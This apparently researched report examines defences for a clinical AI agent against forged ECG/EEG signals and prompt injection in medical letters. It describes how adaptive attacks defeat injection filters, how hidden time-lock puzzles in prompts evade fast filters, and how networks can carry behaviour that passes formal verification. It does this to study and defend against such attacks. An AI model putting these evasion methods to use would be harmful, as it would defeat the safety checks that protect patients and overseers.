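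max(0, *p*₁ + *p*₂ − 1) ≤ P(*A* and *B*) ≤ min(*p*₁, *p*₂).

The possible relative error grows as the decoders become more reliable. If each fails 5% of the time, multiplying the rates gives 0.25%, but the true joint rate could be up to 5%, twenty times as high.

To narrow this range, designers have to attack both decoders at once and count how often the second fails when the first does. Testing each decoder separately can't narrow it, nor can measuring how often they agree on unaltered recordings. Tai ran the joint attack on a subset of the recordings. At a quarter of the full perturbation size, when the first decoder output the wrong command, the second did too in 89% of cases. This rose to 97% at half size and 100% at full size. The decoders' failures were not independent, even though their internal designs differed.

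### What provenance and agreement stopped

A provenance rule that ignored requests from untrusted text cut the share of context-only attacks that produced the attacker's command from 100% to 0%. Both rates follow from how Tai wrote the routing software, which followed untrusted requests unless the rule was on. They confirm that the rule addresses the right part of the system, but they don't measure how well a hospital could label its sources. The pattern was the same when a language model, Claude Opus 4.7, replaced the fixed software.

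Provenance does not help against the joint attack, because the altered EEG arrives through the trusted channel. All 800 joint attacks succeeded even when both agreement and provenance were required. In a separate test, Tai attacked only recordings that both decoders had classified correctly, with an average confidence of 96%, and all 800 attacks again succeeded.

Stronger decoders helped only partly. Tai trained some of them on attacked recordings and made them abstain when they were unsure. Between 59% and 69% of attacks still succeeded when the attacker knew the decoders' parameters. The decoders also performed much worse on unaltered recordings, with the share that produced the target command falling from 50% to about 21%. An attacker who could only submit 200 queries and see the decoders' scores succeeded 7 to 9% of the time.

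The joint attack also depends on precise timing. When Tai shifted a finished perturbation by four readings relative to the EEG, its success rate against both decoders fell from 100% to under 20%. Random shifts would not be a dependable defence, though, because a smoother perturbation still worked 76% of the time after the same shift. All these attacks edited stored data, so they don't show that anyone could deliver such a perturbation through electrodes on a person's head.

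### Do two models always fail together?

Language models share many errors even when nobody attacks them. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that pairs of models often gave the same wrong answer, and that more accurate models had more strongly correlated errors. Two models with no publicly known connection chose the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84%, below the best single model's 91%, although at least one model was right on 98% of the questions. If the home patient's agent asks a second language model to check the first one's reading of a letter, the second model may catch far fewer errors than its accuracy suggests.

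Two models are harder to fool at the same time when they must agree on more than a one-word answer. Chen, Monteuuis and Petit (2026), in *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks*, compared the outputs of two models for the same street scene. One model drew boxes around objects and the other traced their outlines. The software counted a match only if both models found the same type of object in the same place, then combined the matches into a score between 0 and 1.

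| Attack | Average agreement score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.91 |
| On the box model only | 0.10 |
| On the outline model only | 0.06 |
| On both, without trying to make them agree | 0.34 |
| On both, also trying to make them agree | 0.52 |

The last attack ruined both models' accuracy, but it could not make their mistakes match as closely as their normal results do, so the detector still separated attacked images from clean ones with an AUC of 0.95. Two left-or-right decoders always agree when both are wrong, because there is only one wrong answer, whereas a street scene may contain dozens of objects, each with a position, size and label.

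This suggests requiring two ECG models to agree on the time of each beat and the height of the ST segment, as well as the rhythm label. Nobody appears to have tested this against a joint attack. The street-scene result may be optimistic, because Chen and colleagues aligned the models' preliminary guesses in their attack, not the final score that the detector used, and they acknowledge that the attack could be improved. Even a perfect detector of this kind would miss a realistic forged ECG, because two accurate models would agree on what it showed.

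### A separate confirmation recording

Tai's other defence is the separate confirmation recording that the attacker cannot reach. A third decoder has to find the same command in that recording, and conformal calibration sets the decoder's threshold to keep false accepts (unauthorised commands it confirms) below a chosen target. Tai tested two confirming decoders, the small TinyEEGNetB and the somewhat more accurate EEGNetV4.

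| Target for false accepts | TinyEEGNetB: false accepts | TinyEEGNetB: genuine commands accepted | EEGNetV4: false accepts | EEGNetV4: genuine commands accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0% | 6.0% | 0.3% | 10.4% |
| 1% | 0.4% | 15.0% | 0.6% | 19.1% |
| 5% | 5.3% | 33.5% | 4.8% | 37.0% |
| 10% | 11.9% | 45.2% | 9.8% | 46.8% |

The paper's abstract reports that 15% of genuine commands were accepted at a false-accept rate of 0, but the detailed results give 6%. The 15% figure is for the 1% target, at which three of 800 unauthorised commands were accepted. Tai also reports a false-accept rate of 0 for a confirmation rule that knew the true command in advance. This is a useful upper limit, but no real agent could apply such a rule.

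Even at the loosest target, the small decoder rejected more than half of genuine commands. It was right only about 80% of the time, and a threshold strict enough to exclude most of its mistakes also excludes many correct answers. A user could retry a rejected cursor command, but the delay might matter if the command was a call for help.

The small decoder's false-accept rate was 11.9%, or 95 of 800 cases, above its 10% target, which allows 80 on average. The 95% confidence interval runs from 9.8 to 14.3%, so a true rate of 10% is just compatible with the result. If the cases were independent and the true rate were exactly 10%, 95 or more false accepts would occur about one time in twenty. Tai tested six targets with two decoders, so one excess of this size is not surprising. The target also applies only on average across calibration sets. Tai attributes the excess to the limited sample, which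 is plausible, but a small difference between the calibration and test recordings could also have contributed. EEGNetV4's 9.8% doesn't rule out such a difference, because a different decoder can make different errors.

A calibration mistake can raise the false-accept rate more than chance can. When the confirming decoder had been trained on the calibration recordings, its scores on them were not typical of its scores on new recordings. With a 5% target, the false-accept rate was then either 9.1% or 17.8%, as the paper gives different figures in different places. When the calibration recordings were kept out of training, the rate was 5.3%.

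Tai then let the attacker alter the confirmation recording too, at the 5% target:

| Source of the confirmation recording | False accepts, recording out of reach | False accepts, recording attacked |
|---|---|---|
| Same person, same session | 5.3% | 99.8% |
| Different person | 4.8% | 99.9% |

The result depended on the attacker's access, and taking the confirmation from a different person made no real difference. A second recording through the same compromised headset or phone would therefore add little protection.

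The study involved left and right commands, not clinical decisions, and wrong commands had no consequences. Tai paired only recordings from the same day, so the results don't cover removing and refitting the headset or changes in the signals over weeks. For the home patient, the closest equivalent would be a nurse who records a new ECG on separate equipment before anyone acts on a proposed drug. The error rates would differ, but the nurse's recording would also have to be out of the attacker's reach.

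### Sensors that share a device or network

Channels from the same hospital monitor can be less independent than they look. The Contec CMS8000, the patient monitor with the firmware backdoor, tracks ECG, heart rate, blood oxygen, blood pressure, temperature and breathing, according to CISA's *Contec CMS8000 Contains a Backdoor* (2025). Comparing its ECG with its oxygen sensor can reveal a loose electrode, but an intruder who controls the monitor can change both readings, so the comparison can't reliably detect the intrusion.

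The FDA warned that an attacker could take over one of these monitors and corrupt its data, and could exploit all the vulnerable monitors on a network at the same time. A second monitor of the same model would therefore not be an independent check either. The agency advised staff to look for differences between the displayed vital signs and the patient's physical state. A nurse can take the patient's pulse by hand, without relying on the monitor. In July 2025, the manufacturer released a patch that removes the monitor's networking functions.

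Researchers working on driverless cars have studied this problem in more detail. *Defending Multimodal Fusion Models against Single-Source Adversaries* (2022) describes a general defence in which a network is trained to find the "odd one out" among several channels, and only the channels that are consistent with each other are passed on. The defence assumes that the attacker controls one channel. An attacker who controlled two out of three could make the genuine channel look like the odd one out, and the defence might then discard it.

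A single attack can sometimes deceive two separate sensors. *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR* (Cao, Wang and colleagues, 2021) presents a 3D-printed object that deceives both a car's camera and its lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. The two sensors work on different physical principles, but the same object is in front of both. Similarly, anyone who can move the home patient's patch and wristband to another person could defeat a check that compares their readings. The ECG and the pulse would agree beat for beat, because both would be real signals from the same heart.

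Khan and Hasan (2026), in *Cross-Modal Phantom*, instead simulated two coordinated attacks, adding a false car or pedestrian to a camera image and a matching cluster of points to the lidar data. The vehicle's software reported the false object in 342 of 400 scenes (85.5%). They edited recorded data and did not build the equipment for a physical attack. A physical attacker would need to know how the two sensors are aligned and deceive both within about a tenth of a second. An attacker who forged a patient's ECG and pulse separately would face a similar difficulty, since each false pulse would have to follow its false heartbeat by a believable delay.

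To protect cross-modal checks, *Autonomous Cyber Defense in Connected Vehicles* (2026) proposes sensors that an attacker can't compromise by the same route, and hardware that proves a sensor's output is unaltered before the software analyses it. If the patch's hardware signed its readings, someone who controlled the phone could delay or block them but could not change them without invalidating the signature. Like encryption, a signature would not stop an attack on the sensor itself, such as Foo Kune and colleagues' radio attack.

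### One certificate for several channels

Designers can also try to guarantee that the agent's decision withstands limited changes to all its channels at once. Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024) describe *MMCert* as the first certified defence for models that combine several types of data. It divides each channel into elements, such as video frames or single sound readings. It then repeatedly picks a few elements at random from every channel, classifies each selection, and takes the majority label.

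The attacker may change up to *r*₁ elements in one channel and *r*₂ in the other, each by any amount. Selections that miss all the changed elements still give the same vote as before. If the channels contain *n*₁ and *n*₂ elements and the software picks *k*₁ and *k*₂ of them, the share of selections that miss every change is

*ρ* = [C(*n*₁ − *r*₁, *k*₁) / C(*n*₁, *k*₁)] × [C(*n*₂ − *r*₂, *k*₂) / C(*n*₂, *k*₂)],

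where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* elements from *n*. Multiplying is justified here, unlike with the two decoders' failure rates, because the software makes the random choices independently for each channel. Apart from a tiny rounding correction, the label is certain to stay the same if its lead over the runner-up is at least 2(1 − *ρ*).

Wang and colleagues tested this on clips of people expressing emotions. Each clip had 108 video frames and 79,380 sound readings, and the software picked 5 frames and 1,000 sound readings each time. If an attacker can make eight changes in each channel, *ρ* is about 0.61, so the winning label needs a lead of 78 percentage points. The method guaranteed a correct label for more than 40% of the clips. An older certificate, designed for one channel but applied to both together, guaranteed none.

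With ten changes in each channel, the guaranteed share fell to zero. A guarantee then requires a lead of 93 points, but the software took only 100 votes per clip, and even a unanimous result establishes a lead of only about 83 points at the chosen confidence level. More votes would help a little, but at twelve changes *ρ* falls below one half, and no number of votes would be enough.

These attacks change very little of the sound, since eight readings are 0.01% of the clip. The certificate would suit an ECG with a few corrupted readings, but not the forged heart attack. If an attacker raises the ST segment for a tenth of a second in each of ten beats, 500 of the 5,000 readings in a ten-second window change. To keep *ρ* above one half, the software could pick no more than six ECG readings at a time, far too few to diagnose anything. If the attacker replaces the whole ECG, every selection contains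 forged readings and there is no guarantee.

The method treats a slightly altered reading and a completely false one alike. *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (Delattre, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measures change in a way suited to each type of data. Its certificate covers both a limited number of changed or added tokens and a limited overall change to an image at the same time. The same mathematics could apply to a note and an ECG.

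Certifying each channel separately would not be enough, because each certificate assumes that the other channel stays the same. Suppose the model decides to page the nurse on 90% of noisy copies of the input. The worst allowed change to the ECG might reduce this to 60%, and so might the worst allowed change to the note. Either change alone leaves a majority, but both together might not. The right response can also depend on both channels. Atrial fibrillation may be no surprise in this patient while she takes her blood thinner, and stopping the drug may be reasonable for someone without the arrhythmia, but the nurse should be paged if she has the arrhythmia and has stopped the drug. Delattre and colleagues therefore calculate the worst case for both changes at once.

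They tested the certificate on 400 internet memes that a safety classifier flagged only when it saw the picture and caption together. They could certify 38% of the memes against an image change of size 0.5 and three added tokens, but almost none with five or more added tokens. A version of MMCert's method certified none of the memes they tried, because picking parts of the picture and caption independently destroyed the combination that made them unsafe.

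Even the 38% relies on a very cautious rule. The filter counts a meme as unsafe if more than 0.0046% of its noisy copies look unsafe, so one unsafe vote in 10,000 is enough. In a test with 20 memes, attacks within the certified limits raised the share of "safe" votes to about 74%. The certificate held, but a majority-vote filter would have let the memes through. A clinical filter with a threshold this low could page the nurse constantly unless its classifier almost never judged harmless inputs unsafe.

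*COMMIT* (2024) certifies combinations of driving sensors against geometric transformations of the scene. It found that models using several sensors were more robust to these transformations than models using one. This result is encouraging for accidental changes, but an attacker who rewrites the data need not follow the geometry of a real scene. *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, concludes that certification works most naturally for individual components, and that certifying a whole system, from combining the inputs to following instructions, remains difficult.

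No published work appears to have tested a certificate covering several channels at once on biosignals. The closest studies measure how well models cope with poor signals. *PhysioWave-T* (2026) combines EEG, ECG and muscle activity to detect seizures, and gives each channel a reliability score. Corrupting one channel lowered its score from around 0.9 to between 0.24 and 0.65 and left the other scores unchanged. But each score depends only on its own channel, so a clean-looking forged ECG might keep a high score even if it contradicted the other signals. *CardioFusion-AI* (2026) combines ECG and PPG, the pair the home patient wears, and compares ways of merging them when one or both deteriorate. The deterioration was artificial, the test set had only 324 pairs of recordings, and the paper cautions that its results do not show how the models would perform with real faults.

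## Where do certificates stop protecting against realistic attacks?

Even a certificate that covered every channel at once would leave an attacker some options. The certificate may guarantee a different property from the one the patient depends on. The attack may also fall outside the certified set of changes or enter at a point the proof does not cover. Many text filters have no certificate, only a test score, which can become meaningless once attackers adapt to the filter.

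### A check that could not fail

In Bindra's study of EEG classifiers, a check guaranteed the wrong property. Bindra trained EEGNet, a small neural network, to recognise which of four movements a person was imagining, using one recording session from each of nine people. Tested on another session, it was right 59.4% of the time, where guessing would give 25%. An attack then altered the test recordings by at most *ε*, the attack's budget.

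| Budget *ε* | Accuracy under attack | Output check | Recordings certified by a margin test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 53.7% | Passed for all nine people | 0% |
| 0.10 | 48.5% | Passed for all nine people | 0% |
| 0.25 | 33.7% | Passed for all nine people | 0% |
| 0.50 | 17.2% | Passed for all nine people | 0% |
| 1.00 | 3.0% | Passed for all nine people | 0% |

At a budget of 0.25, accuracy fell by 25.7 percentage points, a loss of over two-fifths of the network's correct answers. The output check still passed because it does not account for the margin between the top two labels.

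Suppose the Lipschitz constant *L* is 500 and the correct label leads the runner-up by 2. With a budget of 0.25, the check allows the scores to move by 500 × 0.25 = 125. An attack that lowers the leading score by 1.5 and raises the runner-up by 1.5 changes the label, but it passes the check because it moves the scores by only √(1.5² + 1.5²), or about 2.1.

A margin test checks whether the lead exceeds the largest drop that *L* allows. Here that drop is √2 × 500 × 0.25, or about 177, and the lead is only 2, so the test could not certify the recording at this budget. It could certify the recording only against changes smaller than 2/(√2 × 500), or about 0.003.

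The output check was therefore uninformative, but its mathematics was sound, as Bindra acknowledges. According to the abstract, formal robustness certificates "can pass while task accuracy collapses". This is true of the output check but not of the margin test, which never certified anything.

Bindra suggests calculating *L* more tightly around real recordings, which could help at small budgets. At a budget of 0.05, the network still answered 53.7% of recordings correctly under attack, so the zero in the table may come mostly from the loose bound. At 0.25, no valid certificate could cover more than 33.7% of recordings as both correct and stable, because the network got the rest wrong, either from the start or under attack.

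### Ordinary-looking changes outside the certified set

A margin test guarantees the right property, but only for changes within its radius. For the home patient's ten-second ECG, the smoothing certificate worked out earlier had a radius of 0.116 millivolts for the whole window of 5,000 readings. The sizes below assume ten heartbeats, each with a triangular spike 1 millivolt high and 60 milliseconds wide.

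| Change to the recording | Overall size | Multiple of the certified radius |
|---|---|---|
| The ECG arrives 2 milliseconds late | 1.2 millivolts | 10 |
| The ST segment rises by 0.2 millivolts for a tenth of a second in every beat | 4.5 millivolts | 39 |
| Yesterday's ECG replaces today's, with the spikes at different moments | 14 millivolts | 120 |

The delay would not change a cardiologist's diagnosis. A distance measure that tolerates small shifts could in principle cover the delay, but Liu and colleagues' version would give this spiky signal a radius of zero.

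A real heart attack can also raise the ST segment, so a classifier that kept the label "normal" under every such change would miss real heart attacks. Enlarging the certified set is therefore the wrong remedy for this change. Jia and Liao's slow waves, which mostly imitated heart attacks, exploit this overlap. If the waves average half their permitted height across all twelve leads, their overall size is about 18 millivolts, or roughly 160 times the radius. A heart attack label may fit the altered recording reasonably well, even though the recording no longer reflects the patient's condition.

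A stability certificate is even less able to cover a replaced recording. Suppose today's ECG shows atrial fibrillation, yesterday's shows a normal rhythm, and the classifier labels both correctly. Neither recording can lie within the other's certified radius, because every recording within that radius must have the same label. Yesterday's ECG also has its own certified radius, so if someone submits it in place of today's, the software could correctly report that the label "normal" is stable. The same is true if someone substitutes another patient's ECG.

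In the master's thesis *Adversarial Robustness in Biomedical Time-Series Models*, Tiwari tested classifiers that detect irregular heartbeats from ECGs and epileptic seizures from EEGs. Slow changes to the signal, below 5 cycles per second, reduced performance most for both. Protecting the band from 5 to 20 cycles per second, which contains much of each heartbeat's main spike, made the ECG classifiers more robust, but the EEG classifiers remained sensitive to slow changes. Rarer classes were also more vulnerable than common ones, so a classifier could have a good average robustness score and still be easy to fool about a rare but dangerous condition.

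### Replayed recordings

A detector might still notice a replay that a certificate cannot cover. *IoMT-SecAlarmBench* (Ugwuabonyi and Perkins, 2026) tested this on ECG and PPG signals from 627 recordings of intensive-care alarms. It paired altered copies of 1,173 ten-second windows with the originals to compare what a monitor would have done with and without each attack.

A replay attack replaced the current signal with about two seconds of earlier signal from the same patient or another one. Another attack sped up or slowed down four seconds of both signals together, which changed the apparent heart rate. Six detectors were trained only on normal windows. A seventh method compared the heart rate with the pulse rate and checked that a pulse followed each R wave within 80 to 600 milliseconds and that the delay stayed steady.

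| Attack | AUC, six learned detectors | AUC, timing check |
|---|---|---|
| Replay of the PPG only | 0.49–0.55 | 0.56 |
| Matching replay of ECG and PPG | 0.50–0.55 | 0.55 |
| ECG and PPG sped up or slowed down together | 0.49–0.54 | 0.54 |

None of the methods worked, since guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. A matching replay should evade a comparison between channels, but a replay of the PPG alone should be detectable because the old pulses no longer follow the current heartbeats. Ugwuabonyi and Perkins explain that beat timing in intensive care varies too much for a two-second replay to stand out in a ten-second window.

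Cai and Venkatasubramanian, by contrast, detected about 99% of substituted ECGs, but their attacker replaced the whole window and their detector was trained on the individual patient's signals. The two results are compatible, and together they suggest that an attacker should replace as little as possible and that a check on the home patient's signals needs to examine individual beats, not average over a window.

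These short replays could also silence alarms. To reduce false alarms, one simulated monitor sounded only when the ECG and the PPG indicated the same emergency. Replaying the PPG alone suppressed 38% of this monitor's alarms, and replaying both signals suppressed 48%. These percentages are rough because they come from only 47 windows in which the monitor had sounded an alarm, and the monitor missed many real emergencies. Very short spikes were also hard to detect, but they rarely changed the monitor's decision, so a detector's miss rate alone is a poor measure of danger.

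A classifier trained on examples of the attacks identified them with an F1 score of 0.97, but it recognised only two of 92 windows that contained genuine emergencies and labelled 71 of the other 90 as attacks. If the home patient's agent used such a classifier to discard suspicious data, it could discard the recording of a real emergency. A suspected attack should therefore trigger a page, just as an abnormal rhythm does.

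Ugwuabonyi and Perkins conclude that detecting coordinated attacks probably requires information from outside the waveform, such as device provenance or cryptographic authentication, but they tested neither. If the signature suggested earlier for the patch's readings also covered their timestamps, the server could reject a recording replayed from yesterday even if it looked normal.

### Interference before the proof begins

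A certificate for a digitised recording covers every change within its radius, whether malicious software or a radio wave caused it. But it does not limit how large a change someone can cause at the sensor. If *s*(*t*) is the true signal and *m*(*t*) is the interference, the device records

*s*′(*t*) = *s*(*t*) + *m*(*t*).

In Foo Kune and colleagues' 2013 experiments, the attackers aimed to make *m*(*t*) much larger than *s*(*t*). A certified classifier could have given a stable label to the false heartbeat on their ECG machine. Shielding and electrical filters weakened the interference but did not eliminate it. For implanted pacemakers, the team proposed looking for heartbeats that appear too soon after a pacing pulse to come from real heart tissue. A patch cannot use this test because it does not pace the heart.

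More recent work extends the threat to brain signals. *Threat Vectors and the State of the Art in Defense Methods* (2026), a survey of neurotechnology security, describes an experiment that injected false EEG signals by radio from about three metres away, including through walls. The attack worked on a virtual keyboard, a drone controller and a meditation application without access to their software. A strong enough transmission could completely override the person's real signals.

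Attacking the home patient's ECG this way would be harder. *Radio Adversarial Attacks on EMG-based Gesture Recognition Networks* estimates that overwhelming a muscle signal takes 10,000 to a million times as much power as overwhelming an EEG, because muscle signals reach millivolts while EEG signals are measured in microvolts. An ECG is also around a millivolt. But the same paper warns that wearable devices often lack strong shielding, and an attacker who adds a small, well-chosen perturbation does not have to overwhelm the signal.

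Preprocessing creates a similar gap. Bindra altered EEG recordings after the software had cleaned and standardised them, and notes that real interference enters earlier and interacts with those steps. Suppose the patch's software rescales every ECG so that its tallest spike measures 1 millivolt. If a poor electrode contact reduces the raw spike to 0.25 millivolts, the software multiplies the whole recording by four. A radius of 0.116 millivolts after rescaling then corresponds to only about 0.029 millivolts at the electrode, even before allowing for the attacker's effect on the scaling factor, so a hospital that knew only the first number would overestimate its protection by a factor of four.

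### Rounding errors and altered software

Rounding errors can make a computed radius much too large. *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic* (Voráček and Hein, 2022) gives an example in which the standard procedure certified a radius of 1.26, although an input only 0.8 away received a different label.

Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022), in *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, looked for such errors in models not designed to fail. They searched for altered images of handwritten digits that lay just inside the computed radius but received a different label. They found them for up to 23% of images with simple linear classifiers and up to 21% with randomized smoothing, although they had set the smoothing procedure's chance of error to 0.1%. For an ordinarily trained small network, they found altered versions of 9,671 test images, and an exact verification tool wrongly certified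 1,531 of those test images (15.8%) as safe at that distance.

These rates depend on how the software measures the size of a change. Common numerical software can round the size down, so a change slightly outside the radius appears to be inside it. When Jin and colleagues instead used a guaranteed upper limit on the size, the highest success rate against the trained linear classifiers fell from 23% to 0.16%. Some of the errors appeared only in the thirteenth decimal place. Such errors don't help an attacker who can alter an ECG by 39 times the radius, but they matter more to an auditor, because one counterexample disproves a guarantee that is supposed to have no exceptions.

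Subtracting a small safety allowance from the radius is unreliable because the rounding error depends on the model and the data. Jin and colleagues instead replaced each number with an interval that must contain the exact value, and used the lower end of the resulting radius. Their attack then never succeeded against randomly generated linear classifiers. For smoothing, Voráček and Hein offer a corrected procedure that runs at essentially the same speed as the original when input values are limited to fixed steps, as in a digitised ECG. On the image classifiers they tested, the corrected radii were very similar to the old ones, so designers have little reason not to use the corrected procedure.

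A valid proof about the mathematical model may not apply to the program the hospital runs. The same sum can give different results on a computer depending on the order of the operations and the precision of the numbers. For example, 16,777,216 + 1 − 16,777,216 gives 0 in the common single-precision format and 1 in double precision. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) built networks with hidden behaviour that such differences trigger. The networks passed verification but could change their decisions arbitrarily on the targeted hardware and software. All the tested verifiers were vulnerable.

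This attacker must be able to shape the network and know where it will run, which suggests a dishonest supplier or someone who has broken into one. Verifying the model with more precise arithmetic does not help if the hospital runs the less precise version. Szász and colleagues suggest that fixed-point arithmetic could make proofs about the deployed program possible, because it can limit rounding errors in advance.

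In a simpler attack, an intruder could replace the certified classifier on the server, so that the certificate no longer describes the software being run. A signed copy of the certified program lets the server detect the replacement, but it would not reveal hidden behaviour that the supplier included before signing.

### Text filters against attackers who adapt

Most filters for prompt injection have no certificate, so hospitals have to judge them by the attacks they stopped in tests. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, examined how far such results can be trusted. They attacked 12 published defences for language models, most of which had attack success rates near zero in their original tests. Some attacks used a program that wrote a text, measured how well it worked, and used the result to write a better one. More than 500 people also took part in an online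 attack competition.

| Defence | How it works | Success of fixed attacks | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks the text that the model should trust | As low as 1% | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | As low as 1% | Above 95% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on known attacks | 2% | 96% |

Separate filter models, which are small classifiers that read the input and flag suspected injections, did little better. Adaptive attacks got past three of the four filters in over 90% of cases and past the fourth, PIGuard, in 71%. Many of the successful attacks looked like routine office notes and did not openly tell the model to ignore its instructions. A filter could catch more of them only by flagging many more harmless texts, and combining several filters did not solve the problem.

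The attackers in these tests had advantages that some real attackers would lack. The automated attack on the filters received each filter's verdict and confidence score after every attempt. Nasr and colleagues set no tight limit on computing power, because they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken, not how much computing it would take. Among the home patient's possible attackers, a relative who can read the agent's answers comes closest to having these advantages. The tests used general tasks and models from 2025 or earlier, so the percentages may not apply to a current clinical agent.

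Nasr and colleagues' results show why a low attack success rate on a fixed list of attacks is weak evidence that a defence works. On a selected set of scenarios, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while at least one human attacker succeeded in every scenario. A defence that survives the automated search may still fail against people. Nasr and colleagues nevertheless consider filters worth using because they are easy to add and stop some unsophisticated attacks.

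A certified rate, such as erase-and-check's, would not fall in this way as long as the additions stayed within its limit. An adaptive attacker would have to exceed the limit or write a harmful text that the underlying classifier does not recognise.

### How much can a fast filter understand?

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* presents a theoretical result about prompt filters that are much faster than the language model they protect. The result uses time-lock puzzles, which are quick to create but take a set amount of computation to solve, even with many computers.

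In the proof, an attacker hides a harmful instruction inside such a puzzle and encodes the puzzle in the word choices of an innocent-looking prompt. The model has enough time to solve the puzzle and follow the instruction, but a significantly faster filter does not have time to solve it and cannot detect that the prompt contains one. The filter therefore cannot block these prompts without also blocking innocent ones.

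The theorem requires several assumptions:

- Time-lock puzzles exist, as cryptographers generally believe.
- The filter runs much faster than the model and cannot inspect the model's internals when it judges a prompt.
- Innocent prompts vary enough to leave room for a hidden message.
- The model decodes and obeys hidden puzzles. The proof constructs such a model and does not show that existing ones behave this way.

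Two further theorems cover slower filters whose running time cryptographers still consider feasible. In these cases the model cooperates with the attacker, using either a shared secret or a public key. The paper acknowledges that its models are contrived, but notes that security flaws which once seemed artificial have later caused real losses, such as the 2016 theft of over $60 million in Ethereum.

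For the home patient's agent, the special model is the least plausible assumption. It would be realistic if a supplier had hidden such behaviour in the model, as in the networks that Szász and colleagues built. An outsider who plants a false guideline needs no puzzle, because the text is readable and the difficulty is checking whether it is true.

The assumption about varied prompts also suggests a defence, which is to restrict what the patient can enter. Unlike a free-text message, a form on which the patient picks one of five symptoms has almost no room for a hidden instruction. The theorem does not apply to such a form, and the software can check every possible entry in advance. However, the patient can't report symptoms that aren't listed.

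### When a narrow certificate still helps

Supporters of certification can reply that a limited guarantee is still valuable. A certificate for small changes rules out every attack in its set, including those not yet invented, and forces attackers to make larger changes, which may be harder to make or easier to notice.

Jia and Liao's training experiments offer some indirect support. Retraining a classifier only on ordinary perturbations, much smaller than their slow waves, still made it withstand most of the slow waves. A classifier trained only on the slow waves resisted just 3% of the small perturbations. Resistance to small changes can therefore extend beyond the changes used in training. However, this resistance was not certified, and Jia and Liao do not report whether they recomputed the slow wave to attack the retrained classifier, as an adaptive attacker would.

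A certificate makes an attacker's task harder only if the easiest attack inside the certified set is easier than every attack outside it. The attacker must then use the easiest attack outside the set. Someone with the password to the home patient's message account can plant a false note in minutes, and certifying her ECG classifier would not make that any harder. For someone who can alter only the patch's wireless signal, the certificate would rule out the smallest perturbations and leave only larger ones.

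Those larger changes also have to be noticeable, and the ECG certificate does not meet this condition. If an attacker shifts every reading by the same amount, the certificate covers shifts of up to 1.6 microvolts. Jia and Liao give 10 microvolts as a typical limit for perturbations meant to be invisible, so shifts between 1.6 and 10 microvolts are outside the certificate but still too small for a cardiologist to see.

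The reply is stronger for guarantees that restrict where an input comes from rather than how much it can change. Under the earlier rule that doses come only from entries the physician has signed, an attacker has to forge a signature, get into the physician's account or deceive the physician.

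## What would the two defences cost and require in a hospital?

A hospital would have to combine several partial guarantees to protect the home patient's agent, and nobody appears to have tested such a combination in a clinical agent.

### A false letter and an irregular rhythm

Suppose the outside clinic's false letter arrives in the morning. It says that the patient's heart rhythm is regular and that she no longer needs her blood thinner. At 14:10 the patch records an irregular rhythm.

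The server first checks where the inputs came from. It verifies the signature and timestamp on the patch's readings and labels the letter as an outside document that no physician at the hospital has signed. According to the FDA's current guidance for manufacturers, *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026), this kind of authentication verifies that data are intact, not that they are valid.

The signal filter then classifies noisy copies of the ECG and labels most of them "atrial fibrillation". The text filter finds no command in the letter, which reads like ordinary clinical prose. In the cross-modal check, the wristband's pulse is as irregular as the ECG, so the two readings match. The software also removes the letter's claim about her rhythm because the week's heartbeats contradict it.

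The language model processes the remaining input and proposes paging the nurse. It may also propose stopping the blood thinner, because the letter still contains that recommendation. A fixed program allows the page but holds the drug change until a physician approves it.

| Stage | Guarantee | Attack that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Provenance | Nobody altered the signed readings after signing | Interference at the sensor, a stolen account, or a patch on another person |
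| Signal filter | The label survives changes below the certified radius (0.116 millivolts per window in the earlier example) | A raised ST segment or a replaced recording |
| Text filter | A limited number of added tokens can't hide text that the classifier already recognises as harmful | A plausible false claim or a missing warning |
| Cross-modal check | A bounded false-alarm rate, if new windows resemble the calibration windows | Consistent changes to both channels, or a false claim that no sensor can test |
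| Decision | None about medical correctness | Persuasion by whatever text remains |
| Action limit | No drug change without a physician's approval, if every order passes through the program | A page that the agent never sends, or a physician who believes a false summary |

Only the action limit guarantees anything about what happens to the patient. It can stop a harmful order, but it can't make the agent act, for example by paging someone when a forged ECG looks normal.

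Adding stages also adds false alarms. If three checks each wrongly flag 1% of windows, together they may wrongly flag up to 3%. The reduction in missed attacks is much harder to predict, because an attack that evades one check may evade the others too.

### Eighty-six false alarms a day

If the cross-modal check wrongly flags 1% of the patch's 8,640 ten-second windows a day, it raises about 86 false alarms per patient per day. If each alarm takes a nurse two minutes, one patient's false alarms would take nearly three hours a day. A nurse responsible for 50 such patients would receive a false alarm every 20 seconds.

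Hardly any alarms would be real. Suppose attackers manipulate one window in 100,000 and the check catches 90% of those. The share of alarms that are real is then

(0.00001 × 0.9) / (0.00001 × 0.9 + 0.99999 × 0.01) ≈ 0.0009,

or about one in 1,100. Catching every manipulated window would only improve this to about one in 1,000, so the designers have far more to gain from reducing false alarms. For half the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to 0.0009%, or one false alarm per patient every 13 days. To set such a threshold by conformal calibration, they would need at least 111,000 genuine windows, which is also about 13 days of recording. The threshold would then depend entirely on the single most unusual window.

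The rate of one in 100,000 is an assumption, since nobody knows how often such attacks happen. It could mean one manipulated window every 12 days, or one hour-long attack in about 11 years of monitoring.

The hospital could run the check only when the agent proposes a drug. With two proposals a day, a 1% false-alarm rate means one false alarm every 50 days on average. This would work against attacks that make a patient look ill, but it would miss an ECG altered to look normal, because the agent would propose no drug and the check would never run. Some checking therefore has to be continuous, though a flag could start an automatic second measurement instead of going straight to the nurse.

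### Waiting for more evidence

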